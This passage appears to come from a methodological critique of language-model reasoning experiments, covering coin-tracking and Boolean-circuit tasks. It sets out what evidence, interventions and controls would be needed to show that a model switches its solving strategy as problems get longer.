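The coin experiment shows that the third model uses selective tracking, but it doesn't show that this is why the model outperforms the other two. To test this, the researcher should also make the failing models write only the red total. If their accuracy at 50 moves rises from 10% to 85%, the difference in strategy can account for most of the gap. If it stays at 10%, the third model's advantage must depend on something else.

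The experiment also does not show that the third model changes its procedure as problems get longer. The model may track only the red box even at 5 moves. Demonstrating a change would require evidence that it tracks all the boxes on short problems and only the red one on long ones.

A convincing finding of a strategy switch therefore requires:

- a description of both procedures that predicts something other than level accuracy, such as which steps the model writes or which mistakes it makes;
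- evidence from tool logs, traces or internal activity that the model uses each procedure where the explanation says it does;
- an intervention that blocks the new procedure and lowers accuracy on the hard problems, with a smaller effect on the easy ones;
- a check that the intervention does not lower accuracy for an unrelated reason, such as longer output or a confusing instruction.

The researcher should test the same problems with and without the intervention, and repeat the runs so that ordinary variation isn't mistaken for an effect. When some models succeed and others fail, another test is to give the failing models the new procedure.

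The Boolean circuit experiments come closest to meeting these requirements. To test R1's backtracking, a researcher could stop the trace at the first contradiction and make the model answer, as a rough substitute for removing a tool. If backtracking explains the flat curve, accuracy should fall most on formulas with few working assignments. The researcher would also have to stop some traces at a similar length but not at the first contradiction, since any shortened trace leaves R1 less time to find an answer.

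An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may never have used the blocked procedure or may have replaced it with another that works equally well. In the coin test, a model blocked from tracking the red box directly could still track the other four boxes and subtract their coins from the total.
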